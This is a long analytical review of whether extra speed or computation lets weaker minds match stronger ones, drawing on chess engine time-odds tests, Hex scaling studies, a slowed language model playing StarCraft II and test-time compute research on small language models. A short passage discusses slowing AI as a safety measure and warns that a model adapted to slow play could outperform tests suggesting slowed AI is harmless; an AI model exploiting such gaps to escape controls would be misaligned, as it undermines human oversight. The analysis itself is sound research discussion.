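In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding argues that the comparison with chimpanzees misleads people about AI because the most important differences between chimpanzees and humans are "zero-to-one" steps. Humans went from no symbolic language to an advanced one, and from no cumulative technology to a great deal of it. Later minds can improve on both, but they can't take those steps again. For example, a better biologist could refine the theory of evolution but couldn't be the first to come up with it.

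Chimpanzees' ability to pass on knowledge isn't quite zero. The chimpanzee Ai learned symbols, and *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* discusses evidence that wild chimpanzees have built up techniques for cracking nuts, extracting honey and catching termites. Researchers infer this buildup from differences between groups, though, rather than from direct observation. Vinding also relies on the claim that chimpanzees have better working memories than humans, which the later studies undermine, but his main argument doesn't depend on it. Even if chimpanzees already pass on a little knowledge, a small improvement in passing it on can have enormous effects, as in the model above.

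Vinding adds that most of the leap took place between early and modern humans, through culture. Early humans presumably had roughly the same potential to learn science as people today, but had nobody to teach them. This is a good reason not to attribute the whole gap to brains. But it also implies that early humans had a potential that chimpanzees lacked, so a difference between individual humans and individual chimpanzees still has to be explained.

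He also thinks people could understand a future AI far better than chimpanzees understand people, because we already know a lot about physics, computation and economics. He quotes the writer Ramez Naam as saying that physics would let us calculate the limits of a computer built around a star. This seems right about limits, but knowing what a mind can't do is much easier than understanding what it does. Someone who knows the rules of chess can be sure that a grandmaster won't move a bishop sideways without knowing why the grandmaster sacrificed one.

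Yudkowsky presents a similar dispute as a series of replies. One side argues that humans outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better, so the moon landing doesn't measure the power of a single human brain. The more of the achievement we credit to population size or writing, the less we can credit to better brains. His imaginary objector, the one who says that chimpanzees would never understand linear algebra, answers that it is a mistake to divide the credit this way. Culture and individual intelligence have "a joint causal dependency", because science needs both. If achievement is like the area of a rectangle, with individual ability as the width and shared knowledge as the length, it makes no sense to ask which side produced most of the area.

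The next reply is that speech and writing may have been a one-time gain, since a species can start accumulating knowledge only once. Yudkowsky answers that humans may be only 1% of the way over that threshold, because thousands of telepathic copies of Einstein who could pass complete skills to one another would accumulate knowledge far better than we do. But the first 1% may bring most of the benefit. In that case, a thousand minds that share a little knowledge could outdo a hundred million that share none, but even perfect sharing could not let a thousand minds outdo a hundred million that share a little.

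Yudkowsky answers this with the example of the printing press. People had been talking and writing for thousands of years before it, yet it seems to have brought larger gains than either. The simple model supports him, because raising the fraction passed on from 50% to 90% multiplies the eventual total by five, while raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. But the model assumes that each generation adds the same amount, and so much else changed after printing began that we can't tell from history how much of the gain was due to the press.

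### From our lead over chimpanzees to an AI's lead over us

The experiments make it plausible that time alone won't close some gaps between chimpanzees and humans. The chimpanzees in Zambia tried for months without learning a skill that some of them later learned by watching others do it many times, and no chimpanzee has learned a full language despite decades of training. A chimpanzee that rarely builds on its discoveries would gain little even from a million years.

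Whether a similar gap could separate people from AI depends on what an AI would have that people lack. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards but don't dominate them, and leopards sometimes kill chimpanzees. Greater intelligence doesn't always bring the kind of power that humans have over other animals, so humans may have crossed some special divide. The paper says there could be another divide between people and AI, but sees no reason to be 90% confident of it.

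One commenter in the thread suggests that an AI's advantage could come from copying. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, while an AI might copy itself in seconds or minutes. This could give AI systems an enormous lead, because they would lose almost nothing between generations. But the lead would be in speed and in keeping knowledge, and wouldn't require any ideas that people can't form. People could still learn from what such systems wrote down, whereas a chimpanzee can't learn physics from a textbook however long it has to read.

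## Games in which one side gets less time

Nobody can speed up a chimpanzee's brain, but we can easily give one chess program more time than another. Giving one side less thinking time is called a time handicap. If the handicap makes two unequal players score equally, it gives the exchange rate between them for that game at that pace. Chess programmers have run such contests for decades, mainly to test new versions of their programs, and researchers have run similar ones with other games.

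### Elo ratings

The usual measure of strength is the Elo rating, which chess organisations also use for human players. Only the difference between two ratings matters. A player rated D points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the available points, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. The expected score is 64% for a lead of 100 points, 76% for 200, and 91%, or odds of ten to one, for 400.

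A single rating for each player, such as Elo, can be misleading. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, points out that Elo ratings rest on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. That assumption fails completely in rock-paper-scissors. The developers of Stockfish, a leading chess program, say that ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare and that measuring small differences in strength takes tens of thousands of games.

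Draws also reduce the rating lead that a side gains from extra time. *Useful data*, a page of test results from the Stockfish project, describes 1,000 games between a copy of Stockfish with eight minutes per game and a copy with one minute. The copy with more time won 561, drew 434 and lost five. Because of the draws, it scored only 78%, which corresponds to a lead of 218 rating points.

### What a doubling of time is worth

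In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, who helped build the chess computer Belle, played it against versions of itself that looked further ahead. He estimated that doubling its speed added about 100 rating points, though the gain shrank once Belle's rating reached about 2,000, the level of a strong club player.

Modern engines also gain less from extra time as games get longer. Having eight times as long is worth roughly 390 points to Stockfish in games with ten seconds a side, but only the 218 points above when the slower copy has a minute. That is about 130 points per doubling at the fast pace and 73 at the slower one. Better engines gain less too. In five-second games, a 20% time advantage was worth 38 points to Stockfish 7 and 25 to Stockfish 15. In a forum post, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass says that top engines gain almost nothing from a doubling of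 their time.

Draws account for some of this. In *Stockfish and Dragon time odds matches*, a 2021 forum discussion, Larry Kaufman commented on a match between two copies of Stockfish 14, one with twice as much time. About 85% of the games were ending in draws, so the measured gain would be small even if the copy with more time won nearly all the rest. Blass guesses that a version of chess without draws would still reward extra speed.

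Suppose a player is 400 points behind and wants to catch up by thinking for longer. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) plots results for Houdini 3, a top engine from around 2013. The table shows some of the gains Houdini made by examining twice as many positions before each move.

| Positions per move | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 280 |
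| 32,000 to 64,000 | 179 |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 134 |
| 512,000 to 1,024,000 | 115 |
| 1,024,000 to 2,048,000 | 93 |
| 2,048,000 to 4,096,000 | 79 |

Houdini gains 400 points when it goes from 2,000 positions per move to about 2.5 times as many (1.35 doublings). Starting from about 290,000, the same gain takes 14 times as many (3.8 doublings).

Beyond the end of the table, the speed-up needed for another 400 points depends on how quickly the gain from each doubling keeps shrinking. Over the whole test, the gain fell by an average of about an eighth with each doubling. If that continued, the next 400 points would take about 800 times as much thinking. Over the last three doublings, however, it fell by about a sixth each time. If that continued, all further doublings together would add only 395 points, so no speed-up would close a 400-point gap. The measurements are too few and too noisy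 to show which rate of decline is right.

Yudkowsky mentions, without endorsing it, a related argument that self-improving AI will fizzle out because most tasks need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. In chess this is true of Elo points, and even a little optimistic, since the gain from each doubling of computing power tends to shrink. But a steady gain of 70 points per doubling would multiply a player's odds of winning by 1.5 each time, so whether the returns look poor depends partly on the scale used to measure performance.

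### Old engines with more time

Houdini played against itself, so its results show only how much extra time helps a single method. Matches between old and new engines show how much extra time a worse method needs to match a better one. hippke found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021.

The time ratio that makes two engines equal changes with the length of the game. The Stockfish project tested version 14, from 2021, against version 17, from 2024. When version 17 had ten seconds a game, version 14 needed about six times as long to match it. When version 17 had a minute, eight times as long was not enough, and the project estimates that version 14 would need about 16 times as long. The newer engine apparently makes better use of extra time. This fits the earlier point that the advantage of a lower branching factor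 grows with depth. For example, Stockfish 10 has to examine about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach a nominal depth of 49 moves.

These tests also show why an exchange rate can be more informative than a rating gap. In the ten-second games at equal time, version 17 led by 165 points when games began from positions that favoured one side, but by only 108 when they began from ordinary positions, which produce more draws. Yet the time handicap that made the two versions equal was about sixfold in both cases.

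To test a wider gap, hippke used Rebel 6, an engine from the mid-1990s. With equal time on modern hardware, Rebel played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drew 18 and lost the rest. The two scored about equally when Rebel examined 800 times as many positions per move (16 million against Stockfish's 20,000).

hippke reached that figure by slowing Stockfish down, and speeding Rebel up to match Stockfish at full strength might take far more. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* distinguishes the two tests with an invented example. A new engine might beat an old one with 1% of the old one's computing power, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new one's power to compete on modern hardware.

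The Rebel results suggest that the difference could be even bigger. By hippke's estimate, hardware about 200 times faster than a 1990s computer raised Rebel's rating by 274 points, or 36 per doubling. It was still 941 points behind Stockfish 13. At that rate, it would need another 26 doublings, a speed-up of nearly 70 million times, and more if the gain per doubling kept shrinking. This estimate combines ratings from different lists, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor. But it suggests that slowing a strong player until a weak one can compete is a poor way to estimate how fast the weak one must be to compete at the strong one's normal pace.

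Hobbyists have also tried similar handicaps. *Stockfish 1 with 12 threads and 2 hours vs Stockfish 17.1*, a post from November 2025, describes a game in which the old engine had 120 times as long as the new one. Their ratings were 496 points apart, so each doubling of time would have had to be worth 72 points to make them equal. The new engine won, but one game is very little evidence.

goni-K26, in *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*, ran a much larger test in May 2026. Houdini 6, a 2017 engine that judges positions by hand-written rules, played 20 newer engines that judge them with small neural networks. Houdini had a hundred times as long. After 36 games against each opponent, it had scored 358.5 points out of 720, almost exactly half. Stockfish 17 did better than most, taking 23.5 points out of 36. The exchange rate was therefore about 100 against the newer engines as a group, but higher against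 the best of them.

In one of its losses, to an engine called Hobbes, Houdini missed an attack on its king. At move 20, Hobbes spent less than a second and put itself nearly three pawns ahead, while Houdini spent 98 seconds and evaluated the position as almost level. According to an AI-written commentary on the game, the handicap "made no practical difference". But over the first 30 rounds Houdini beat Hobbes nine times, drew 16 games and lost five, so the extra time evidently made up for its worse judgement in most games.

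### Judgement that comes from training

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, judged positions better than the engines of its day but searched far fewer of them. It learned by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its neural network estimates who will win from a given position and suggests which moves are worth examining. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that in 1,000 chess games against the engine Stockfish, with equal time, AlphaZero won 155 and lost six. It still won the match with a tenth of Stockfish's time. At shogi, or Japanese chess, it won 46% of its games against the champion engine Elmo with a hundredth of Elmo's time.

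Stockfish needed more than ten times as much clock time as AlphaZero to keep up, and Elmo needed roughly a hundred times as much. The ratios are much larger if we count positions instead. AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 60 million, so with a tenth of the time AlphaZero examined about one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. But AlphaZero does far more arithmetic for each position, using special chips that Stockfish can't use. How much extra speed it takes to make up for lower intelligence therefore depends heavily on what counts as a thinking step.

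In Go, the researchers tested AlphaZero against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, only with equal time. AlphaZero won 61% of the games, a lead of about 78 Elo points.

Training AlphaZero's judgement took a lot of computation. For chess, 5,000 chips generated practice games for about nine hours. Jones measured the trade-off between this kind of training and search during play, using Hex, a game in which players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and try to connect their own two sides. Hex never ends in a draw, and a program called MoHex plays it perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, so Jones could use it as a fixed standard.

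Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method and saved copies at various stages to compare weaker and stronger versions. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points, until play was nearly perfect. On the 9 × 9 board, a tenfold increase in training could replace about a 15-fold increase in search. By these figures, a player could close a 400-point gap with 6.3 times as much training or about nine times as much search.

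These rates assume that the player can switch to the best network for each budget. When Jones gave a single network more search, its performance followed an S-shaped curve, improving quickly at first and levelling off by 512 positions, the largest search Jones tried. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports that in similar experiments with the board games Connect Four and Pentago, networks of a given size also approached a limit as training continued, and larger networks had higher limits. This is some evidence that how much a mind can learn from unlimited practice depends on its size, at least for small networks playing board games.

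Jones also noticed that a player with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of the time. The same would happen if the player with twice the computation drew twice as many random numbers and the highest number won. A player with k times as many draws would win k games for every one it lost, so ten times the computation would be worth exactly 400 Elo points. Perhaps Hex players in effect pick the best of a pool of strategies, and more computation gives them a bigger pool. Jones thinks the resemblance may be a coincidence. If it isn't, more speed would work as well as better training in Hex, since either would just provide more draws.

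### More time and more players

Eight processors working together for a minute can do as many calculations as one processor working for eight minutes, but they don't play chess as well. When the Stockfish project tested this with ten-second games, the eight processors scored 41% against a single processor with eight times as long. They were still far stronger than a single processor with the same time, so chess is much more like the thousand keys than the row of locked rooms. The project expects large numbers of processors to work together more efficiently in longer games.

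Kasparov's game against a team of 50,000 people also tested the effect of having more players. Nobody on the team thought faster than usual, so his win doesn't show how well one member could have played with 50,000 times as long to think.

Human players also don't divide their time evenly. *Science of Chess*, a series about chess research, describes a 2025 study of 12.5 million online games in which people tended to think longer when further thought would help more. A player who has to play twice as fast can therefore hurry through the easy moves, and may lose less strength than an engine that halves its time for every move. This makes it risky to apply an engine's exchange rate to people.

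These games are too easy a test of the chimpanzee argument in one important way. Every engine has the rules and a procedure that could find the best move given enough time and memory, but a chimpanzee has no such procedure for discovering physics. A 9 × 9 Hex board, for example, has 81 cells, each empty or one of two colours, so there are at most 3^81 positions, or about 4 × 10^38. A program with no judgement could in principle go through them all, so its exchange rate is finite, though enormous.

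### A slowed-down StarCraft player

The board also stays still while a chess player thinks, whereas the surroundings in a real-time task keep changing. *System1-Arena* (2026) points out that most tests of AI models pause the environment while the model decides, and adds a mode in which it keeps running for as long as the model takes to respond.

In October 2024, Leong tried something similar with StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather minerals, put up buildings and train armies without taking turns. As a first test of his proposal for slowed AI, he wanted to see whether a weaker AI could beat a stronger one that had been slowed down. Increasing an AI's response time doesn't change the model, so he reasoned that it would reduce the AI's speed without reducing its quality.

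Leong used TextStarCraft II, software that lets a language model play StarCraft II through text. Every so often, the software summarises the state of the game, including the player's resources, buildings and soldiers and what the player knows of the enemy. The model (GPT-3.5 Turbo, released by OpenAI in 2023) analyses the situation, suggests a strategy and lists orders. The software queues the orders and keeps carrying them out while the model works on its next reply.

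In earlier tests by the software's creators, the game waited for GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies. The model beat the built-in opponent in 11 of 20 games at level 5 ("Hard") and in 84% of games at level 4. When Leong let the game run in real time, the model won no games at level 5. He therefore chose level 1 ("Very Easy") and added a delay to every reply. He based the delays on the model's average response time of 6.153 seconds and ran ten games at each setting.

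| Added delay | Average time per reply | Wins in ten games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 seconds | 10 |
| 100% | 12.3 seconds | 10 |
| 200% | 18.5 seconds | 9 |
| 300% | 24.6 seconds | 7 |
| 400% | 30.8 seconds | 2 |
| 500% | 36.9 seconds | 0 |

The model went from winning every game to losing every game, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The two sides seem to be equal somewhere between four and five times the normal response time, but this is less certain, because a player with an even chance in each game would win seven or more out of ten about 17% of the time.

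Leong concluded that in certain circumstances "speed is all you need". The built-in opponent follows simple rules and can only play StarCraft, but it reacts immediately. The slowed model would order the right defences, but the attack would move on before its orders arrived. In one game it lost, the model had 12,120 unspent minerals after nearly 14 minutes, probably because it couldn't give orders fast enough to spend them.

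Leong also wrote that the model made the correct decisions at every step. That seems too generous, since in the same report the model's output described the game as still in an early stage, and its "army" was 32 workers. Slowing a model down doesn't change its weights, but it can put the model in situations it handles badly.

The experiment shows that a slow player can lose a real-time game to a much simpler fast one. The built-in opponent never had to find a strategy it didn't already have, so the result doesn't show that a weak reasoner can reach a strong one's ideas by thinking faster. Leong also slowed the stronger player rather than speeding up the weaker one, and the Rebel results suggest that these two changes can have very different effects. Making the built-in opponent a thousand times faster might not help it at all, since it already reacts almost instantly.

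The delay also combined two effects, since it made the model's information older and reduced the number of orders it could give. A test in which the model gave just as many orders, but each arrived 30 seconds late, would show which effect mattered more.

It is also hard to separate speed from skill in later experiments with real-time games. *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (2026) compared a tiny network made for the shooting game Doom with much larger general-purpose language models. Even in a slower version of the game, with one decision about every 0.57 seconds, the tiny network took 0.029 seconds per decision and killed ten enemies over ten games. Nemotron, a reasoning model with about 90,000 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), took 26.7 seconds per decision and killed none in five games. But GPT-4o-mini took only 0.62 seconds, survived nearly as long as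 the tiny network, and also killed none, so its problem was apparently how it played. The tiny network was both specialized and fast, and a test that paused the game while each model decided would show how much of its lead came from specialization and how much from speed.

Larger language models usually give better answers but take longer, so the fastest model isn't always the best choice. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) studied this tradeoff in the fighting game Street Fighter and in simulated high-speed trading. Choosing a model's size and numerical precision to suit the time available improved results in both.

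### Criticisms of the StarCraft experiment

One commenter suggested that Leong measure speed by the ratio of the two players' actions rather than in seconds. A six-second delay means little outside StarCraft, but a player who acts half as often as an opponent is in a similar position in many games. Researchers could then plot Elo against the ratio and compare the curve with Jones's results.

Leong agreed that this would be useful, but said the software kept no detailed record of the built-in opponent's actions. He could have used two language models, but the software couldn't run such games in real time. He also pointed out that some actions take longer than others, so equal counts may not mean equal speed.

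Researchers had already met this problem with AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes how DeepMind limited AlphaStar's actions per minute because the game's design assumes human limits. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* explains why this limit isn't enough to make the comparison fair. For example, an accurate click in the middle of a battle is worth more than a routine order, and players also need time to move their view around the map.

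The same commenter's second criticism is more serious. Nobody had trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to play at the slower pace, so it probably played worse than it could have at that pace. A fast player can control each soldier in a battle, but a slow player who tries this will do worse than one who concentrates on the economy and on automatic defences, which don't need constant orders. The commenter compared this to taking away Stockfish's queen, which puts it in positions its developers never prepared it for.

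An AI system that had practised at a slow pace, or could work out how to adapt to it, might do much better than one that was simply slowed down. This matters for safety because researchers might slow down an AI, see it lose, and conclude that slow AI systems are harmless.

Leong replied that this might not apply to reasoning models, which do more of their thinking while they play. Such a model could notice that it was too slow and change its strategy without new training. He thought these models might also be the most vulnerable to a slowdown, since they depend more on time to think. He didn't test either idea. In the Doom experiment, the two reasoning models were the slowest players and survived for less time than the others, but Doom gives a slow player few ways to prepare.

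Another commenter noticed that the software had stopped the model from building a gas-collecting structure because it had no pylon, another kind of building. StarCraft has no such rule, and Leong confirmed the mistake. It probably made little difference to the comparison, since it affected the model at every delay.

### A better experiment

The commenter who raised the problem of training proposed solving it by training agents from scratch in a much simpler game, such as tic-tac-toe on a large board or a version of Pong, in which players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. Each agent would practise at many speeds, so it could learn a strategy suited to each. The games would need only a few processors, and researchers could try any ratio of speeds. Leong was interested but had chosen StarCraft partly because its strategies are varied and people can follow them easily.

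In tic-tac-toe, a player who gets two moves for each of the opponent's has a large advantage without thinking any better. To measure how much thinking helps, the players should take equal numbers of turns and differ only in how much they can calculate before each one, as in Jones's Hex games. Pong is better for testing how quickly a player needs to react.

For each pair of agents, the experiment would produce a curve of the weaker agent's score against its speed-up. If the exchange rate is finite, the curve crosses 50%, and the speed-up at that point is the rate. If the rate is infinite, the curve levels off below 50%.

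The random-number game shows how both can happen. Suppose the stronger player draws numbers between 0 and 1, and the weaker player draws numbers between 0 and 0.9. Numbers above 0.9 stand for ideas that the weaker player can never have. If the stronger player draws five numbers, the chance that all of them are below 0.9 is 0.9^5, or 59%. The weaker player can win only in those games, and it needs about 28 draws to win half of all games, an exchange rate of about 5.5. If the stronger player draws six numbers, the weaker player needs about 95, and the exchange rate rises to 16. If the stronger player draws seven, it gets a number above 0.9 more than half the time, so the weaker player can't win half the games however many numbers it draws.

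The weaker player has the same limit in all three cases, but the exchange rate becomes infinite only when the stronger player has enough time to use its better ideas. An experiment should therefore vary both players' time, because testing only fast games could make a missing idea look like a lack of speed. The rise from 6 to 16 for Stockfish 14 resembles the first two cases. It doesn't show that the third would follow, because a steadily better search method could produce the same rise.

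A curve can also level off for reasons unrelated to ideas. In Pong, no amount of thinking helps a player whose paddle can't reach the ball in time, and in any real-time game, some events are over before a slow player can act. In an easy board game, both players may reach perfect play, so the weaker one catches up only because there is nothing left to learn. Giving the stronger player more time as well would help separate these cases. If it keeps improving after the weaker one has stopped, the game still has room for better play and the weaker player has reached its own limit.

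The same experiment, run with agents ranging from very small networks to large ones, could test Leong's threshold hypothesis on a small scale. If the exchange rate rises smoothly as the gap between two agents grows, a wider gap simply takes more speed to close. If every agent above a certain size can catch up with the largest and every smaller one levels off, there is a threshold. It would be a threshold for Pong or tic-tac-toe, though, and an agent can master either game without forming a new concept.

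## Small language models given more computation than large ones

Language models allow a closer test of the chimpanzee argument than board games do, because they can attempt problems in mathematics and programming that don't come with a list of legal moves. Researchers give a weaker and a stronger model the same question, let the weaker one do much more computation before it answers, and compare the results. This computation is called test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used to train the model.

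A model can spend extra test-time compute on one long chain of reasoning, in which each step builds on earlier ones, or on many separate attempts. Only the long chain resembles faster thought, because a person sped up a thousandfold would have one long train of thought, not a thousand short ones. That person could start afresh a thousand times, but would remember the earlier attempts and probably repeat some of the same mistakes. A language model's new attempt may go quite differently, because it starts with no record of the others and its words are picked partly at random.

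As in AlphaZero's matches, the exchange rate depends on what one counts. A model with 8 billion parameters does about a ninth as much arithmetic per token as one with 70 billion. If the smaller model needs 18 attempts to match one by the larger model, the exchange rate is 18 in attempts but only about two in computation.

### What a thousand attempts can do

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a verifier picks out any right answer. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 1,000 attempts, a model whose p is 0.001 has about a 63% chance of solving the problem, while a model whose p is 0.000000001 has about a one-in-a-million chance. Both models would almost certainly fail a test that allows one attempt, so the result wouldn't show that extra computation would help one of them and not the other.

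Suppose a stronger model solves the same problem half the time, and every model keeps trying until it succeeds. On average, the model with a p of 0.001 needs 500 times as many attempts as the stronger one, which a realistic speed-up could make up for, while the model with a p of 0.000000001 needs 500 million times as many.

The problems in most tests vary widely in difficulty. For example, a test might have 100 problems in five groups of 20. A model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt might be 0.1 in the first group, 0.01 in the second, 0.001 in the third, 0.0001 in the fourth and zero in the fifth.

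| Attempts per problem | Problems solved, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 100 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 55 |
| 10,000 | 73 |
| 100,000 | 80 |

Between ten and 10,000 attempts, the model solves about 20 more problems with each tenfold increase. It can solve only seven more beyond that, however many attempts it makes, so extrapolating from the first 10,000 could overestimate the benefit of further attempts.

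### Small errors in long tasks

Some tasks fail if any one step is wrong. Suppose such a task has 500 steps, and a weaker model gets each step right 99% of the time and a stronger model 99.9%. Over a few steps, the two would be hard to tell apart. But the weaker model would complete the whole task only 0.7% of the time (0.99^500), and the stronger one 61% (0.999^500).

If a verifier checks only the finished work, a model that fails has to start again from the beginning. The weaker model then needs on average about 92 times as many attempts as the stronger one, since (0.999/0.99)^500 ≈ 92. If the verifier checks every step, a model that makes a mistake only has to redo that step. The weaker model then finishes after about 505 step attempts and the stronger one after about 500.5, so a 1% speed-up is enough for the weaker model to keep up.

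The exchange rate in this example is (0.999/0.99)^m, where m is the number of steps between checks. The total length of the task doesn't affect this rate, provided both models can redo the work since the last check as often as they need to.

| Steps between checks | Speed-up the weaker model needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 |
| 50 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 92 |
| 1,000 | 8,500 |
| 5,000 | 4.5 × 10^19 |

No realistic speed-up makes up for the weaker model's lower reliability over 5,000 steps without checks. If an attempt took an hour at normal speed, the weaker model would need about 760 billion years on average to succeed, even running a million times faster. A million-fold speed-up is enough only if there is a check at least every 1,500 steps or so.

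These figures exclude the computation needed for checking and are based on the assumption that mistakes are random. When Meyerson and colleagues had a small model complete a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi, they used voting on every move in place of a verifier. But if a model always gets a particular step wrong, a verifier that rejects its answer each time doesn't help unless the model can use the rejection to find a different approach.

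### Small models that caught up

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models attempt the same problems up to 10,000 times. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. On MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, the even smaller Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% to 57%. Some of those successes may be luck, because the test counted a problem as solved if any of the 10,000 final answers was right, whatever the reasoning behind it.

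Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training included too little code. The result suggests that repetition is a poor substitute for relevant knowledge. It doesn't prove that more attempts would never work, because a model that fails a problem 10,000 times in a row could still have up to about a 3 in 10,000 chance of solving it on each attempt.

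They also compared two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, at equal total computation. The smaller model solved more problems on two sets of mathematical word problems and a set of formal proofs, but the larger one almost always did better on competitive programming. Which model makes better use of the same computation can therefore depend on the kind of problem, even when a verifier is available for both kinds.

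Another test used real software bugs. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of them in one attempt and 56% in 250, while the best system of the time fixed 43% in one attempt. With the same supporting software, five attempts by DeepSeek fixed more bugs than one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29.6% to 26.7%), at about a fifth of the cost. However, a bug counted as fixed if any attempt passed its test suite, and a programmer with a new bug may not yet have tests to identify a correct fix.

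When Brown and colleagues plotted problems solved against attempts on a logarithmic scale, models from the same family produced curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. A sideways shift on that scale means that the small model needs a constant multiple of the large model's attempts to solve the same number of problems. If ten attempts by the small model match one by the large model, then 1,000 should match 100. In matches between old and new versions of Stockfish, by contrast, the multiple rose as the games got longer. The constant multiple applies only to independent attempts, in which neither model can build on its earlier work.

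*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) included reasoning in sequence and counted the compute used in training. It compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times its size. The larger model needs 14 times as much compute for training and for each token it writes, so the small model can use the compute saved on both for thinking. By the paper's formula, a heavily used small model that writes 22 tokens for every token in its training data can use about 16 times its usual test-time compute without exceeding the larger model's total compute. A small model that writes only 0.16 tokens for every training token can use about 258 times its usual amount.

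The larger model answered each question once. The smaller one revised its answers repeatedly, or searched among possible next steps with the help of a separate network trained to score them. The smaller model generally did better than the larger one on easy and medium questions, especially when given the most computation, but extra computation helped it very little on the hardest ones. This roughly fits the formula for repeated attempts. Snell and colleagues ranked the questions by how often the small model itself solved them in 2,048 attempts, so its p was lowest on the hardest ones. If p is 0.0005, the chance that at least one of 258 attempts succeeds is only 12%.

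For the same number of answers, repeatedly revising an answer was slightly better than making independent attempts. Revision alone worked best on easy questions, probably because the first answer was already nearly right. Hard questions often needed a mixture of revisions and independent attempts, because some attempts had to start with a different approach. Choosing the best mixture for each level of difficulty did as well as independent attempts alone with as little as a quarter of the computation, not counting the computation used to find out how hard each question was.

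Some later results look much more dramatic. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model can beat a 405-billion-parameter one on a set of 500 MATH problems. It also reports that a 7-billion-parameter model beat o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two leading reasoning models of the time, on the same problems and on a harder competition. But the small models had help from a process reward model, a separate network that scores each step of a solution, and the best way to use the computation depended heavily on the choice of scorer. The scorer may therefore have supplied some of the ability the small models lacked, which would make the results a poor guide to what they could do by thinking longer without one.

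*FLOP-Efficient Training* (2026), from Huawei and the University of Waterloo, finds that a model saved partway through training can also match the finished version if it gets more test-time compute. In the best case, the partly trained model had used 92% less training computation, a roughly twelvefold difference.

### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Many of these gains disappear when nobody can tell which attempt was right. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempt MATH problems without a verifier. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when they selected one answer per problem, either by taking the most common answer or by using a reward model, the best improvement was from 40.5% to 41.4%. As with Bostrom's poodles, voting fails when the attempts tend to contain the same mistake.

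Software tests are more reliable than a vote, but incorrect programs sometimes pass them. Suppose that on one task, a weak model writes a correct program 20% of the time and an incorrect program that passes the tests 5% of the time. The tests reject everything else. If the model keeps trying until a program passes, that program is correct with probability 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05), or 80%. Running the model faster produces a passing program sooner but doesn't change this probability, so the weak model still can't match a stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt.

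Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks. For most models, they collected at least 200 programs per task on one set and 50 on the other. They used each set's original tests as the verifier, then a much longer list of hidden tests to check whether the accepted programs worked. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

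Stroebl and colleagues found that extra attempts can also do harm if accepting a wrong program is harmful. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right and f the chance that it is wrong but accepted anyway, and suppose a wrong program does c times as much harm as a right one does good. Another attempt is then worthwhile only if p is greater than c × f. Tasks still unsolved after many attempts tend to have a small p. If p is 0.001 and f is 0.01, ten out of eleven accepted programs will be wrong on average. They found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free, and that it was zero for some weak models.

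Most of this effect came from a minority of tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise the limit. The results apply only to methods that accept the first program to pass the tests. A proof checker never accepts a wrong proof, so it imposes no such limit, and a weak model can keep trying as long as its p is above zero.

### What training adds

Much of the progress in language models' reasoning has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and is trained to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeed. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and questions about images, to test whether it gives them new abilities or only helps them find answers in fewer attempts.

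The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version after 128 attempts. To check that this wasn't mostly luck, Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved. The original model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25, and the trained model for 23 out of 25.

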